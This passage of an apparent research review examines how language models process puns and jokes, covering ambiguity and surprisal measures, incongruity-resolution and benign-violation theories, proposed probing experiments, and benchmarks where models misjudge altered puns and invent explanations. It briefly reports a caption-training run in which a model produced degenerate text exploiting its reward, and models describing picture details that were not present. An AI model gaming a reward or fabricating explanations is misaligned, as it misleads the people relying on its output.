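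In 2016, Kao and colleagues published a larger study of 435 sentences, which included puns on words that only nearly sound alike, such as one about a dentist who tells a patient "the whole tooth". According to the documentation of Linglib, a software library that encodes studies in linguistics, puns scored higher than other sentences on both ambiguity (t = 7.89) and distinctiveness (t = 6.11). Among the puns alone, distinctiveness predicted which ones people found funnier, but ambiguity did not (r = .03).

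In *Pun Generation with Surprise*, He, Peng and Liang (2019) calculated rank correlations from the original scores and repeated the analysis on 130 new sentences, 33 of which were puns.

| Correlation with funniness | Ambiguity | Distinctiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Original data, puns and ordinary sentences | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Original data, puns only | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| New data, puns and ordinary sentences | 0.40 | −0.17 (not significant) |
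| New data, puns only | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The result for puns alone held up in a second, small dataset, but distinctiveness did not separate its puns from its ordinary sentences. He et al. suspect this was partly because their sentences were longer and because software, rather than people, estimated how related the words were.

*A Survey of Pun Generation* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists both measures under "funniness". That label is misleading for ambiguity, which helps with recognizing a pun but not with rating how funny it is.

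A perfect balance between two readings may even make a joke less funny. In the funniness ratings that *A Complexity Science Account of Humor* analyzed, the lowest went to "bistable" puns, named after pictures that flip between two interpretations. But these puns also had no story or script, so the ratings can't show whether the balance or the lack of a story made them less funny.

The method also depends heavily on human raters to supply the knowledge about words that its formulas use. *An Ernie-st Attempt at Pun Recognition*, by two Stanford students, Wang and Yan, tried to replace the raters with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. With the original human-based scores, their classifier told puns from other sentences with 82% accuracy, but always answering "not a pun" would have scored about 75%. With BERT's estimates, the classifier did no better than a simple neural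 network. BERT correctly rated "magician" likelier with "hare" and "mad" likelier with "hair". But in a pun about an astronaut who takes a turn as a "whirled traveler", it rated "turn" likelier with "world" than with "whirled".

### Why surprise is not enough

Other accounts start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. *The neurobiology of human sequential signal prediction* illustrates it with "The cat is on the", after which "mat" is less surprising than "rocket". If "mat" had a probability of 1/8 and "rocket" 1/1,024, their surprisals would be 3 bits and 10 bits. Surprisal takes into account word order, which Kao and colleagues left out, and it can be calculated from the probabilities that any language model already produces.

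But a cat on the rocket is surprising without being a joke. Surprisal measures how badly a word fits what came before, and random words fit worst. In the iPhone joke, though, "battery" is fairly predictable after "arrested and charged with", so the largest surprise probably comes earlier, when the police arrest a phone. A detector that looked for a spike in surprisal at the punchline could miss this joke and classify gibberish as one.

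The position of high-surprisal words in a sentence can't define humor either, because it varies among sentences that are meant to be funny. *Dark & Stormy* (2025) compared several collections of humor with sentences from the Bulwer-Lytton contest, whose entrants compete to write the worst opening sentence of a novel. In the standard humor collections, high-surprisal words fell mostly in the first half of the sentence, with a small peak at the end. In the contest entries, they were spread much more evenly.

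He and colleagues found a way to distinguish a pun from nonsense. They compared the printed word wᵖ with the word it stands in for, wᵃ, in some context c:

S(c) = −log [p(wᵖ | c) / p(wᵃ | c)].

They calculated this once for the two words on either side of the pun and once for the whole sentence, then divided the first by the second. The crab who never shared his toys because he was "shellfish" is an example, again with invented numbers. Next to "he was", "selfish" might be 1,024 times as likely as "shellfish", a local surprisal of 10 bits. In the whole sentence, which mentions the crab, "selfish" might be only 4 times as likely, a global surprisal of 2 bits. The ratio is 5. If the word were "carburetor" instead, it would be about as surprising in the whole sentence as it was locally, and the ratio would be near 1.

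The ratio has an advantage over Kao's measures because it takes into account which of the two words is on the page. Changing "bovine" to "divine" in "Yesterday a cow saved my life—it was bovine intervention" removes most of the humor but leaves the two candidate meanings the same. Across such pairs, only the ratio correlated significantly with funniness (0.48). Among puns alone, its correlation was not significant in either data set. This counts against *A Unified Framework for Pun Generation with Humor Principles* (2022), which treats surprisal as a way to pick out the good puns. The paper's program produced puns with a higher surprisal ratio than puns written by people, so a program can also score well by exceeding a level that human writers never needed. The ratio also doesn't work for the iPhone joke, because both meanings of "battery" have the same spelling and S is always zero.

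The ratio approximates resolution, which means finding the reading or rule under which the incongruous punchline makes sense. Psychologists since the 1970s have argued that a joke needs incongruity and then resolution. *Timing is Everything* (2026) describes a later version by Van de Cruys and colleagues, in which the pleasure comes from resolving the surprise faster than expected. Anything that slows the resolution should then make a joke less funny, a prediction that does not follow from surprisal alone. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) claims a "perfect mathematical isomorphism" between its own information-theoretic account of creative quality and incongruity-resolution theory, but even an exact correspondence would not be evidence that the theory is true.

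### Distance between meanings, and training for surprise

A third approach measures how far apart the two meanings are, using the cosine similarity between embeddings, the vectors that language software assigns to words and sentences. In *Testing Humor Theory Using Word and Sentence Embeddings*, Skalicky and Attardo took 1,182 pairs of words or phrases from puns and found that the members of each pair were, on average, significantly less similar to each other than the same words were to their synonyms. They count this as support for incongruity theory, but the support is weak because almost any two words that merely sound alike would be less similar than synonyms, even outside a joke.

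In *Jokes Aside*, De Ponte (2026) tested whether such distances predict how funny people find a joke. Some of the jokes had the form "I like my ice like I like my dreams, crushed". De Ponte measured how close "crushed" is to "ice" and to "dreams", how far apart the two combinations are, and whether the two closeness scores are equal, a property called symmetry. A classifier using these measures sorted jokes into five rating classes with 57.1% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for an earlier system based on word counts and a dictionary.

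The results were worse on two other collections, at 51.1% and 41.8%. The second consisted of 263 jokes from Reddit, 105 of them in a single class, so always guessing that class would be right about 40% of the time. De Ponte still sees a positive sign in the highest-rated jokes, which nearly all had symmetry close to zero, while low-rated jokes varied more. Balance may therefore be necessary for a good joke but not sufficient, which would fit the results for ambiguity. But only 14 of the Reddit jokes were in the top two classes, and a group that small tends to show less spread than a large one even if symmetry is unrelated to quality.

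In *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals*, Carl Anton Lange (2026), a master's student at Chalmers University of Technology, trained a Qwen3 model to write captions for *New Yorker* cartoons from text descriptions. Lange first fine-tuned the model on good human captions to create a baseline, then used reinforcement learning to reward captions that did well with two automatic scorers. One was trained on human ratings. The other, an information measure called CoVO, gave higher scores to captions that were surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

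The extra training didn't help. In 920 ranking judgments, people strongly preferred the human captions and did not rank the further-trained model above the baseline. Some training runs ended in degenerate text that exploited the reward. The judge trained on ratings also misjudged some captions. For one cartoon, it gave a high score to "I prefer it to the spray" and a low one to "Pachydermatologists", the caption people preferred. That caption works only if one sees the hunters in the picture as parasites on an animal's skin.

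Lange concludes that both rewards measured incongruity but not whether anything resolved it. This is a fair reading, and it is evidence against surprise plus relevance as a formula for humor. It is much weaker evidence against Kao's model, because CoVO has no term for a second meaning or for the words that support it. The experiment did not reward distinctiveness, the one measure that had picked out the better puns.

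### Predictions for the inside of a model

Script theory predicts that two representations are present in a model. Probabilistic accounts also predict how strong each one should be.

At "battery", the activations should encode the balance between the word's two senses, the crime and the power cell. The middle layers are the natural place to look, since early layers mostly reflect the word itself and the last ones prepare the prediction of the next word. A researcher could train a probe to tell the two senses apart in ordinary sentences and then apply it to puns. It should give probabilities near 0.5 for puns and near 0 or 1 for plain sentences, and among puns its output should barely predict which are funnier. However, a probe may also give 0.5 when the input is unlike its training data. To rule this out, the researcher could replace "iPhone" with "laptop", "toaster" and "plumber" in turn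 and check whether the probe's output tracks people's ratings of how related each word is to batteries.

Distinctiveness also predicts which words should support each meaning. If one traces the influences on the model's processing of "battery", "arrested" should support the criminal sense, "iPhone" the electrical one, and "charged" both. The same divergence formula could then be applied to the strengths of these influences, and the result should rank puns roughly as people do. A model might pass the first test merely because "battery" has two senses, yet fail this one. Wang and Yan tried something similar without success, summing BERT's attention from the ambiguous word over all layers and heads. Their failure is not strong evidence against the prediction, because the sum mixes attention that follows meaning with attention that follows grammar or position.

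Steering can test this view causally. Adding the direction for one sense and subtracting the direction for the other should shift the balance between them, and a large enough shift either way should make the model stop treating the sentence as a joke and rate it as less funny. The entropy formula also predicts the shape of the decline. Moving the larger probability from 0.55 to 0.75 lowers the entropy by only 0.18 bits, while moving it from 0.55 to 0.95 lowers it by 0.7, so the decline should be slight at first and steepen as the shift grows. If the model's funniness ratings depend on distinctiveness, as people's do, weakening only the influence of "iPhone" on "battery" should lower the rating before the model stops recognizing the joke.

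Steering the model towards an even balance between two readings of a plain sentence should not make it call the sentence a joke. "The sailor was convicted of assault and battery" has nothing to support the power cell reading, so at 0.5 and 0.5 it would be ambiguous but not funny, like "I went to the bank". If the model started calling it a joke, its verdict would be based on ambiguity alone. In all these experiments, the researcher would also have to show that the steering left the model's other answers about the sentence unchanged, since a damaged model may rate everything as less funny.

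The idea that pleasure comes from fast resolution is harder to apply to language models. A transformer runs every word through the same number of layers, so "fast" would have to mean that the second meaning becomes readable at an earlier layer. The psychological theory gives no basis for equating layers with time in a reader's head.

### What is computed, and how

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between explaining what a system computes, which he called the computational level, and explaining the procedure it uses. *Semantic Entropy in Language Comprehension* places surprisal and entropy at the computational level, and Kao's measures belong there too. One objection is therefore that Kao's measures could be entirely correct and still reveal almost nothing about the mechanism.

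Four different systems illustrate the objection. Kao's own program satisfies the measures exactly, and it consists of hand-written formulas, web counts and a table of human ratings. One neural network might weigh both senses of a pun as it reads. Another might, as with scripts, work out the second sense only when someone asks for an explanation. A third might judge new puns by their resemblance to thousands it has memorized. A researcher who only compared each system's verdicts with the ambiguity and distinctiveness of the sentences could get the same correlations from all four.

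One can also calculate an entropy for any system that outputs probabilities. A correlation between a model's joke ratings and the entropy of its word senses would therefore, like a successful probe, leave open whether the model uses that uncertainty.

Despite this objection, the theory does have consequences for mechanisms. Factoring P(m, f | w) requires a system to connect each meaning with the particular words that support it. A model that only added up how much the whole sentence had to do with phones and crime could get the balance right but couldn't calculate distinctiveness. Kao and colleagues also make a claim about processing, proposing that readers of "hare" still consider "hair" because they allow for noise in what they read. The crab joke needs that step, but the iPhone joke doesn't, since both of its meanings belong to the printed word.

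Interventions could distinguish between some of the candidates. A researcher could let a model read the iPhone joke, then block its attention to every word of the joke except "battery" when asking for an explanation. The model could still mention the phone and the arrest if it had already combined the evidence at "battery", but if it works out the second meaning only when asked, it would no longer have access to the words it needs.

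## The view that a joke is a mistaken belief caught and judged harmless

Kao's measures describe the state a pun leaves a reader in, but not the steps that lead there. Several theories from psychology, philosophy and early AI do describe steps. In most of them, the listener takes the text one way, meets something that doesn't fit, and recovers. The theories differ on what makes the recovery funny.

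### Predict, detect, resolve

The psychologist Jerry Suls published an influential version in 1972. Ritchie (1999), in *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory*, restates it almost as a computer program:

1. Read the text and predict how it will continue.
2. Keep reading while the text matches the predictions. If the ending matches too, there is no surprise and no laughter.
3. If something conflicts with the predictions before the ending, the result is puzzlement.
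4. If the ending conflicts with them, search for a "cognitive rule" that makes the ending follow from the earlier text. Success produces laughter, and failure produces puzzlement.

In one of Suls's examples, O'Riley is on trial for armed robbery. When the jury finds him not guilty, he says "Wonderful" and asks whether that means he can keep the money. According to Suls, the listener predicts that O'Riley will ask whether he can go. The question about the money conflicts with that prediction until the listener applies the rule that a jury can acquit a guilty man.

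Ritchie doubts that listeners predict anything so specific, since "Thank you" would have been just as natural. He also points out that Suls never said how large a conflict must be to start the search. Because a cognitive rule can be any logical proposition, definition or fact of experience, people presumably use such rules to understand ordinary sentences too.

Ritchie distinguishes Suls's model from a similar one he calls surprise disambiguation, in which the punchline conflicts with the obvious reading of the setup but fits a hidden one, as in Raskin's doctor joke. A program could process such a joke without making a mistake, by computing every reading of the setup as it went along and picking the one that fits the punchline. Or it could keep only the obvious reading and backtrack when that fails, which would mean making a mistake and correcting it.

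The iPhone joke fits neither model well. Its surprise comes at "arrested", which is too early for Suls's algorithm. The algorithm produces puzzlement there and no laughter at the predictable ending. Surprise disambiguation requires the punchline to contradict the obvious reading, and "battery" doesn't. Ritchie found the same problem with a riddle about a cookie that cried because its mother had been "a wafer" so long. A crying cookie is odd from the start, and the pun supplies a reason for it. To cover such jokes, the theory has to include cases where the setup creates the incongruity and the punchline resolves it.

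### Censors, mirth and the cost of a wrong belief

In *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, Minsky (1980), one of the founders of AI, tried to explain why people have a sense of humor. He started from the unreliability of common sense. A child can reason that ten is nearly eleven, eleven is nearly twelve, and so on, until ten is nearly a hundred. Each step looks fine, and the general rule behind them is usually useful. Minsky therefore proposed that people keep such rules and add "censors", which learn to recognize the states of mind that come just before a known mistake and steer thought away from them.

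In this account, a joke leads the listener to make a reasoning error safely. Minsky thought that the most common element in humor was a sudden change of frame, his term for a stored description of a typical situation, much like Raskin's script. Often a single word causes the change. Laughter then interrupts the faulty line of thought while keeping attention on it, so that a mental censor can learn to suppress it. This would explain why jokes wear out. People don't tire of sexual jokes in the same way, which Minsky attributes to the censors for sex learning slowly. He offers little independent evidence for that, so the exception remains a weakness in his account.

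A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it reads, so it can't form a lasting censor from a joke in a conversation. Training could still have produced censors, and Minsky suggests what might happen without them. He describes a schizophrenic patient who saw a penny, said "copper, that's a conductor", and ran to a streetcar to speak to the conductor. If a model has components that suppress irrelevant senses of words, removing them should make it find puns in ordinary sentences. For example, it might explain "The sailor was convicted of assault and battery" as a joke about electricity. Such components would also address a problem JAPE failed to solve, which was ignoring the financial sense of "bear". But Minsky described censors a quarter-century before Yudkowsky's cutoff of 2006.

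Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams put the error at the center of their theory in *Inside Jokes* (2011). In Tufts Now's *Everyone's a Comedian* (2012), Hurley explains that minds constantly fill in gaps with quick guesses, most of which are good enough. Some are wrong, but checking them takes effort, and Dennett says that "the only way it gets done is if it's fun". In their theory, mirth, the pleasure of finding something funny, is the reward for checking.

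*Inside “Inside Jokes”* (Greengross and Mankoff, 2012), a review of the book, lists the theory's conditions for humor. A belief must be active in the listener's working picture of the situation, and it must have entered unnoticed and been taken as true. The listener must then discover that it is false, without strong negative emotion as a result. In Steven Wright's line "Some people are afraid of heights. Not me, I'm afraid of widths", the listener assumes without noticing that "heights" means high places. On hearing "widths", the listener realizes that Wright is using "heights" to mean the dimension.

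The reviewers think this view works well for jokes with a setup and a punchline, but they give counterexamples. A crossword solver who takes the clue "Pop star" to mean a singer, and then sees that the answer is "nova", has corrected a hidden belief without laughing. People who rewatch a *Seinfeld* episode laugh even though they know what is coming. A corrected belief therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for mirth. This matters less for a study of comprehension than for a theory of laughter, because the crossword solver still had to go through the steps that the view describes.

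The iPhone joke is again difficult for the theory, because at "battery" the belief that the phone faces a criminal charge turns out to be true within the story. A defender could say the reader falsely believed that "charged" had only one relevant meaning. But if that counts as a belief, readers hold one about nearly every word they read. Greengross and Mankoff similarly complain that nobody has given rules that would let independent judges agree on what counts as a hidden commitment.

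### A wrong that is also all right

According to *Benign Violations* (McGraw and Warren, 2010), people find something funny when they see it as a violation of how things ought to be and, at the same time, as benign. Like the mistaken-belief view, this one requires harmlessness, but the violation need not be a mistaken belief.

In one of their experiments, 73 people on a university campus read a short text about a man whose father had told him to do whatever he wished with the father's ashes. In one version the man buries the ashes, and in the other he snorts them. A research assistant who didn't know which version each person had read watched for smiles and laughter. Of those who read the snorting version, 32% showed amusement, compared with 8% of those who read the burial version. The participants then said whether they could see the act as wrong and whether they could see it as not wrong.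 Among those who answered yes to both, 44% had shown amusement, compared with 13% of the rest.

Pooling the two versions weakens the second comparison, because the 13% group then includes people who read about an ordinary burial and saw nothing wrong with it. The participants also gave their judgments after reading, which shows that they could take both views but not that they held both when they smiled.

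McGraw and Warren's theory still differs from the error-catching one because it requires a person to recognize the violation and the reason it is harmless at the same time. In the account by Hurley and his co-authors, the mind discards the first belief in favor of another. In the iPhone joke, the violation could be the arrest or the misuse of the word "charged", and both are benign because nobody has been hurt.

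Two older theories give a researcher much less to look for. Superiority theory attributes amusement to feeling better than the butt of the joke, but the iPhone joke has no butt. Relief theory, which Freud developed, holds that a joke lets a forbidden thought through and releases the energy that was suppressing it. Both theories describe how a joke affects the listener's feelings but not how the listener finds the second meaning. They also predict amusement in cases that aren't funny. McGraw and Warren observe that unintentionally killing a loved one would be incongruous, assert superiority and release aggressive tension, but would not be funny.

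### What happens in a listener's brain

If people go through these steps in order, recordings of brain activity might show them. *From incoherence to mirth* (Mayerhofer and Schacht, 2015) used 48 German jokes whose effect depended on the last word. In one of them, a child who has just turned 14 asks to be allowed a bra and makeup. The mother refuses and adds, "And eat up your soup, my son!" Mayerhofer and Schacht also wrote two other endings for each joke, one that makes sense but isn't a joke (here, "girl") and one that makes no sense ("father").

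They expected three stages after the last word, each with its own electrical signal at the scalp. The conflict should produce an N400, a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word that is hard to fit into its context. Revision should produce a slower negative wave over the left front of the head. Earlier studies had found this wave between 500 and 900 milliseconds, mainly in people who understood the jokes. Signs of emotion should come last.

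Mayerhofer and Schacht's evidence was stronger for the first stage, an early conflict, than for a separate stage of revision. Joke endings took longer to read than sensible ones and produced signs of an N400. Nonsensical endings produced a stronger and longer N400, as one would expect if readers of the jokes soon found an interpretation that fit. But "father" may simply be a worse match for the text than "son". Mayerhofer and Schacht call their evidence for the two later waves incomplete. They also found that readers' pupils widened more at the jokes and attribute this to emotion, but pupils also widen with mental effort.

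Brain imaging is much slower than electrical recording, but it can show where activity occurs. Chang, Chan and Chen (2023), in *Verification of the Four-Stage Model of Humor Processing*, scanned 54 people as they read jokes in three parts. The first part set up an expectation, the second was strange and hard to understand, and the third made sense of it. The second part mainly activated regions in the middle of the temporal and frontal lobes. The third part activated other frontal regions and part of the parietal lobe, which the researchers link to resolution, and the amygdala, the nucleus accumbens and other regions, which they link to amusement.

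The design builds much of this order into the jokes. The researchers chose texts whose second part readers had rated as unusual and hard to understand, so the scans can't show that a one-word punchline sets off the same sequence. Because resolution and amusement both occur in the third part, the experiment separates them by location in the brain, not by time.

Other studies support the division between understanding a joke and enjoying it. Bekinschtein and colleagues (2011) used jokes that depend on ambiguous words and found more activity in the brain's reward regions for jokes that people rated funnier. Prenger and colleagues (2023) used two humor tasks to study the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, and linked its upper (dorsal) part to comprehension and its lower (ventral) part to enjoyment. Like a probe in a language model, a scan shows only that activity accompanies a function,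 so it can't show whether someone without the ventral part would still understand the joke. A researcher can run the equivalent experiment on a language model by deleting the relevant direction.

### Why a transformer cannot revise the setup

People can reread. Mayerhofer and Schacht cite work by Coulson and colleagues in which readers' eyes moved back through the text after the punchline. A left-to-right transformer can consult its earlier activations but can't change them. Let h(i, ℓ) be the vector at word i after layer ℓ. Then

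h(i, ℓ) = F[h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1)],

where F stands for everything the layer does. The list on the right stops at word i. The same holds at the layer below, and so on down to the first layer, which receives only the words themselves. The vector at word i can therefore depend on words 1 to i and on nothing after them.

In "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with battery", the vectors from "The" to "with" would be the same, apart from rounding, if the last word were "theft", so copying any of them from one run to the other changes nothing. If "battery" leads the model to treat "charged" as having a second meaning, the model must store that result at "battery" or at a later position, such as the full stop, the user's question or the words of its own answer.

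The process theories are easier to test in a model than in a person. The activations over the setup record how the model understood it before the punchline, and nothing that comes later can change them. A researcher can also give the model the same setup with many different endings, and its state before each ending will be identical, whereas a person who has already heard the setup will remember it.

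In the prompt, an instruction such as "Explain this pun" should come after the joke, because a model that reads it first can look for a second meaning from the beginning. The joke should also appear only once, because in a second copy "charged" comes after the first "battery", so its vector can already contain the reinterpretation. Comparing "charged" in the two copies could be a useful separate experiment, since it would show what knowledge of the punchline adds. None of this applies to models such as BERT, which read in both directions.

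The constraint limits where a reinterpretation can happen, but it doesn't show that one does. A model that kept both meanings of "charged" available from the start would have nothing to correct at the punchline.

### Commitment, error, resolution

The process theories predict three internal events in a fixed order: a commitment to one reading during the setup, an error signal where the text stops fitting that reading, and a new reading that fits the whole text. The German joke and the iPhone joke can each be arranged into sets that separate the error signal from the new reading.

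| Text | Where the conflict comes | What resolves it |
|---|---|---|
| "Eat up your soup, my girl" | Nowhere | Nothing to resolve |
| "Eat up your soup, my father" | Last word | Nothing |
| "Eat up your soup, my son" | Last word | The child is a boy |
| The plumber charged with battery | Nowhere | Nothing to resolve |
| The teapot charged with battery | "arrested" | Nothing |
| The iPhone charged with battery | "arrested" | Phones have batteries and people charge them |

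An error signal should appear in the second and third texts of each set, but a resolved reading should appear only in the third. If a direction separates jokes from sensible texts but responds just as strongly to "father" and to the teapot, it is detecting oddity rather than humor.

Commitment is easiest to test with the German joke. A researcher could stop the text before the last word and ask the model whether the child is a boy or a girl. If the model gives "girl" a probability of 0.95, it has committed itself, while 0.6 would suggest that it is keeping both possibilities open. Probes at the earlier words should give the same result. For the iPhone joke, the researcher could check whether the model represents only the legal sense of "charged" before the word "battery".

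The error signal has to be more than surprisal, which the researcher can calculate from the model's output whether or not the model represents its own surprise. The architecture also limits when such a signal can arise. Each layer takes the previous layer's vectors as input, so the position of "son" can't use an expectation of "girl" until at least one layer after that expectation has formed at "my". The final layer's vector at "my" goes only to the output, so a model that compares the expected word with the actual one must form its expectation before that layer. It could instead check "son" directly against what it has stored about the child.

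The resolved reading should then appear in later layers or at later words. Layers have a causal order, because each one works on the results of the layers before it, though they don't correspond to milliseconds. In this joke, the probe has to detect that the child who wants the bra is a boy. A probe for "boy" alone would be misleading, since the word "son" activates that idea by itself.

Finding the three events in order would not show that one leads to the next. According to Suls, the conflict starts the search for a rule, so deleting the error signal should prevent or at least weaken the resolved reading. In the iPhone joke, a researcher would delete the signal at "arrested" and at the words that follow, in case the model had already copied it forward, and then ask for an explanation. If the model explained the phone's battery just as well without registering that the arrest was odd, it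 would be detecting only that the sentence supports two meanings of a word, which is all that Kao's measures require, rather than resolving an incongruity.

Judging a joke funny should also depend on understanding it, but not the reverse. Deleting whatever the model uses to judge funniness should change its funniness ratings but leave its explanations intact. Deleting the resolved reading should damage both, because a listener has to get a joke before enjoying it. As with steering, the researcher should check that the model's other ratings, such as politeness, stay the same.

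Benign violation theory predicts that increasing the harm a model represents in a scene will lower the model's funniness rating without changing its explanation of the pun. It also predicts that both the violation and the reason it is harmless will be readable from the model's vectors right after the punchline, whereas the error-catching theory allows for the rejected belief to have faded by then. Under both theories, the setup's vectors still hold the old belief, so the theories differ only about what the model carries forward from the punchline.

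### A theory of mirth without the mirth

An obvious objection is that Hurley, Dennett and Adams set out to explain mirth, a feeling that nobody has shown language models have. They argue that people need mirth as a reward for checking their beliefs, because checking takes effort and people would otherwise neglect it. A language model's training corrects its wrong predictions automatically, whether or not the model detects them. If models neither feel mirth nor need it, the theory may have nothing to explain in them.

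The theory has parts that can be studied separately. A person has to commit to a belief and discover that it is wrong before getting the reward. Hurley told Tufts Now that psychologists could test the "cognitive-mechanical details" of the theory, although its evolutionary story is hard to prove. A researcher can look for the commitment and the discovery in a model without deciding whether the model enjoys anything.

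This reply succeeds, but the theory loses much of what made it about humor. Ritchie noticed that nearly all the steps in surprise disambiguation describe a simple misunderstanding equally well. A researcher who leaves out mirth and finds the remaining steps in a model may therefore have found a general mechanism for correcting misreadings, in jokes and elsewhere. To check, the researcher could locate the error signal in jokes, delete it, and see whether the model also stops recovering from misleading text such as the crossword clue "Pop star". If it does, the mechanism explains how models understand jokes but isn't specific to them. I expect this outcome, because training text contains far more misleading sentences than jokes.

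### Training a model on the steps

In *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*, Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) built the theory into the training of models that can process images. Bob Mankoff, who reviewed *Inside Jokes*, is a co-author. The models were given captions from the *New Yorker* cartoon contest and had to pick the right one for a cartoon out of five, or the more popular of two.

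Training had three stages. The first used a large collection of material about cartoons and captions, along with general text. In the second, the model learned to imitate written analyses that describe the scene, name what is odd about it and find the caption that makes sense of the oddity. For a cartoon of a giant amoeba in an airplane seat, the caption chosen is "I don't care if he's single-celled, he should have bought two seats." In the third, reinforcement learning rewarded correct choices, a fixed format, attention to the important parts of the picture and good style.

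The largest model chose the more popular caption 76.1% of the time, up from 55.6% before this training. People without special experience did so 65.6% of the time, and OpenAI's o3, an older model by late 2026, did so 62.9% of the time. On a harder set of pairs, in which both captions had done fairly well in the contest, the largest model scored 50.9%, close to chance.

Vural and colleagues also trained their smallest model with some of the stages left out.

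| Training added | Right caption out of five | More popular of two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 55.1% |
| Reading about cartoons | 41.0% | 51.7% |
| Written analyses | 47.0% | 56.9% |
| Rewards | 56.7% | 59.0% |
| All three | 59.7% | 64.4% |

They call the written analyses the main source of improvement, but their figures don't support this. On the first task, rewards alone produce 14 of the 17 points gained, and the analyses alone produce about 4. On the second task, no single stage produces half of the full gain, so the combination seems to matter there. A better test of the theory would be to train another model on analyses of the same cartoons, equal in length and quality, that leave out the steps of incongruity and resolution.

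Even a clear success in that test would concern only what models write, because the experiments measured choices and written reasoning, not activations. They don't show that the trained models detect a conflict internally before resolving it, or that ordinary models do so without the training. The written steps can also have the right form but be wrong. For a cartoon that depended on a Superman catchphrase, a model trained on the analyses focused on the word "plane" and missed the reference to Superman. After the reward stage, it mentioned popular culture and cited a flying pose that wasn't in the picture, but still failed to explain the joke.

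## The view that models match the surface of jokes without understanding them

A model that cites a flying pose the cartoon doesn't contain has learned what an explanation of a joke sounds like without finding the joke. Sceptics think this is the normal case. In their view, a model has learned thousands of cues that tend to accompany jokes, such as stock openings, favorite topics and odd last words, and responds to them. It does well wherever the cues and the jokes occur together, as they nearly always do in tests made from published jokes. It wouldn't need to compare scripts, weigh two meanings or correct a belief.

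Much of the sceptics' case comes from an early study. In *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023), Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for jokes 1,008 times, and more than 90% of the answers were the same 25 jokes. ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately, but it also made up explanations for texts that contained no joke. These results describe a version of ChatGPT that is long obsolete, and later studies have tested whether newer models behave the same way.

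The answer depends on the task. The survey *Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (2026) separates benchmarks that only require a label from those that require an explanation or a new joke. The scores below are all from models released before 2026. Their developers have since released stronger ones, so the scores don't show what current models can do.

### Recognizing a joke after the pun is gone

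A researcher can separate the cues from the joke by keeping the cues and removing the pun. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) does this in two ways.

They first looked for stock patterns in the standard collection of English puns, which dates from a 2017 competition. Six stood out, including "Old … never die, they just …" and "I used to … but …". Of the 173 test sentences that contained one of these patterns, 171 were puns, so a program could score well by learning the patterns alone. RoBERTa, a small older model that they trained on this collection, reached 92.5 on F1, a score that penalizes both missed puns and false alarms. It reached only 64.0 and 65.7 on two other collections that paired every pun with a closely matched non-pun.

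Zangari and Marcuzzo assembled 100 puns and 100 non-puns for each pattern to test seven larger models. One pair was "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" and the same sentence with "chaotic" in place of "a joke". Precision, the share of sentences labeled as puns that are puns, was 15 to 21 percentage points lower than on the standard collection. DeepSeek-R1 found 98% of the puns, but about 30% of the sentences it labeled as puns were not puns.

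The second experiment took 200 puns, half based on words with the same spelling and half on words that sound alike, and replaced the pun word in each with four alternatives. For example, in "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", where "dragon" stands in for "drag on", the replacements were a synonym of "dragon" ("wyvern"), a synonym of "drag on" ("prolong"), similar-sounding nonsense ("brag gone") and a random word ("tick"). Each model classified the sentences one at a time as containing a pun or not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with each model's best prompt.

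| Model | Original puns | "wyvern" | "prolong" | "brag gone" | "tick" | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.8 | 37.3 | 58.7 | 32.5 | 57.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 3 | 88.8 | 29.2 | 44.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 | 90.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.5 | 35.2 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 92.8 | 26.3 | 40.5 | 19.2 | 32.7 | 94.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.8 | 25.5 | 35.3 | 10.5 | 41.8 | 84.7 |
| R1, distilled into Llama | 96.3 | 28.8 | 38.8 | 9.7 | 34.3 | 82.7 |
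| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 97.0 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 | 21.5 | 89.3 |

Averaged over the four replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy was 46 points lower than on the original puns, and Gemini's was 78 points lower. Every model scored below chance on the altered sentences. All of them were good at labeling random sentences "not a pun", but they rarely gave that answer when the rest of an altered sentence looked like a pun.

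The "brag gone" column is the least convincing part of this evidence. "Brag gone" still sounds like "drag on", so a generous reader might accept it as another bad pun, especially since the instructions to most of the models included a pun about a whistling fisherman who was "always out of tuna". Zangari and Marcuzzo also suggest that the models may be "fixing" the sentences by recovering the original pun word and judging the repaired joke. Kao's noisy-channel readers do something similar when they see "hare" and think of "hair". The models' answers for the random words are harder to excuse, though a model might recall the original joke even there if it was in the training data.

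Another result counts against the idea that the models only match patterns. When the prompt also required GPT-4o to name the two words behind each pun, its accuracy on the random replacements rose from 26% to 58%, while its accuracy on real puns fell by only about 4 points. GPT-4o could apparently check for a second meaning, but often didn't unless the prompt required it. The same change made little difference to R1 and made Mistral worse.

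### Explaining a joke that may not exist

Zangari and Marcuzzo also examined the explanations the models gave when they were wrong. Five native English speakers assessed 80 cases from each of three models in which the model had mistaken an altered sentence for a pun. A single explanation could contain several errors.

| Error in the explanation | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
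| The context doesn't support a claimed meaning | 66 | 49 | 50 |
| The two words don't look or sound alike | 50 | 39 | 27 |
| A word has the wrong meaning | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| The two meanings are too similar | 2 | 3 | 2 |

One model explained "wyvern" as a play on "wizen", which means to dry up. It seems to have invented a pun to fit the joke's form, since repairing the joke would have produced "drag on". In another case, the original joke called a decision to take up rock climbing "precipitous", and the altered version read "preset-pit-toes". Llama interpreted this as "ready to jump or spring into action", apparently drawing on the original word. Some of the errors may therefore come from repairing the joke and others from inventing a pun.

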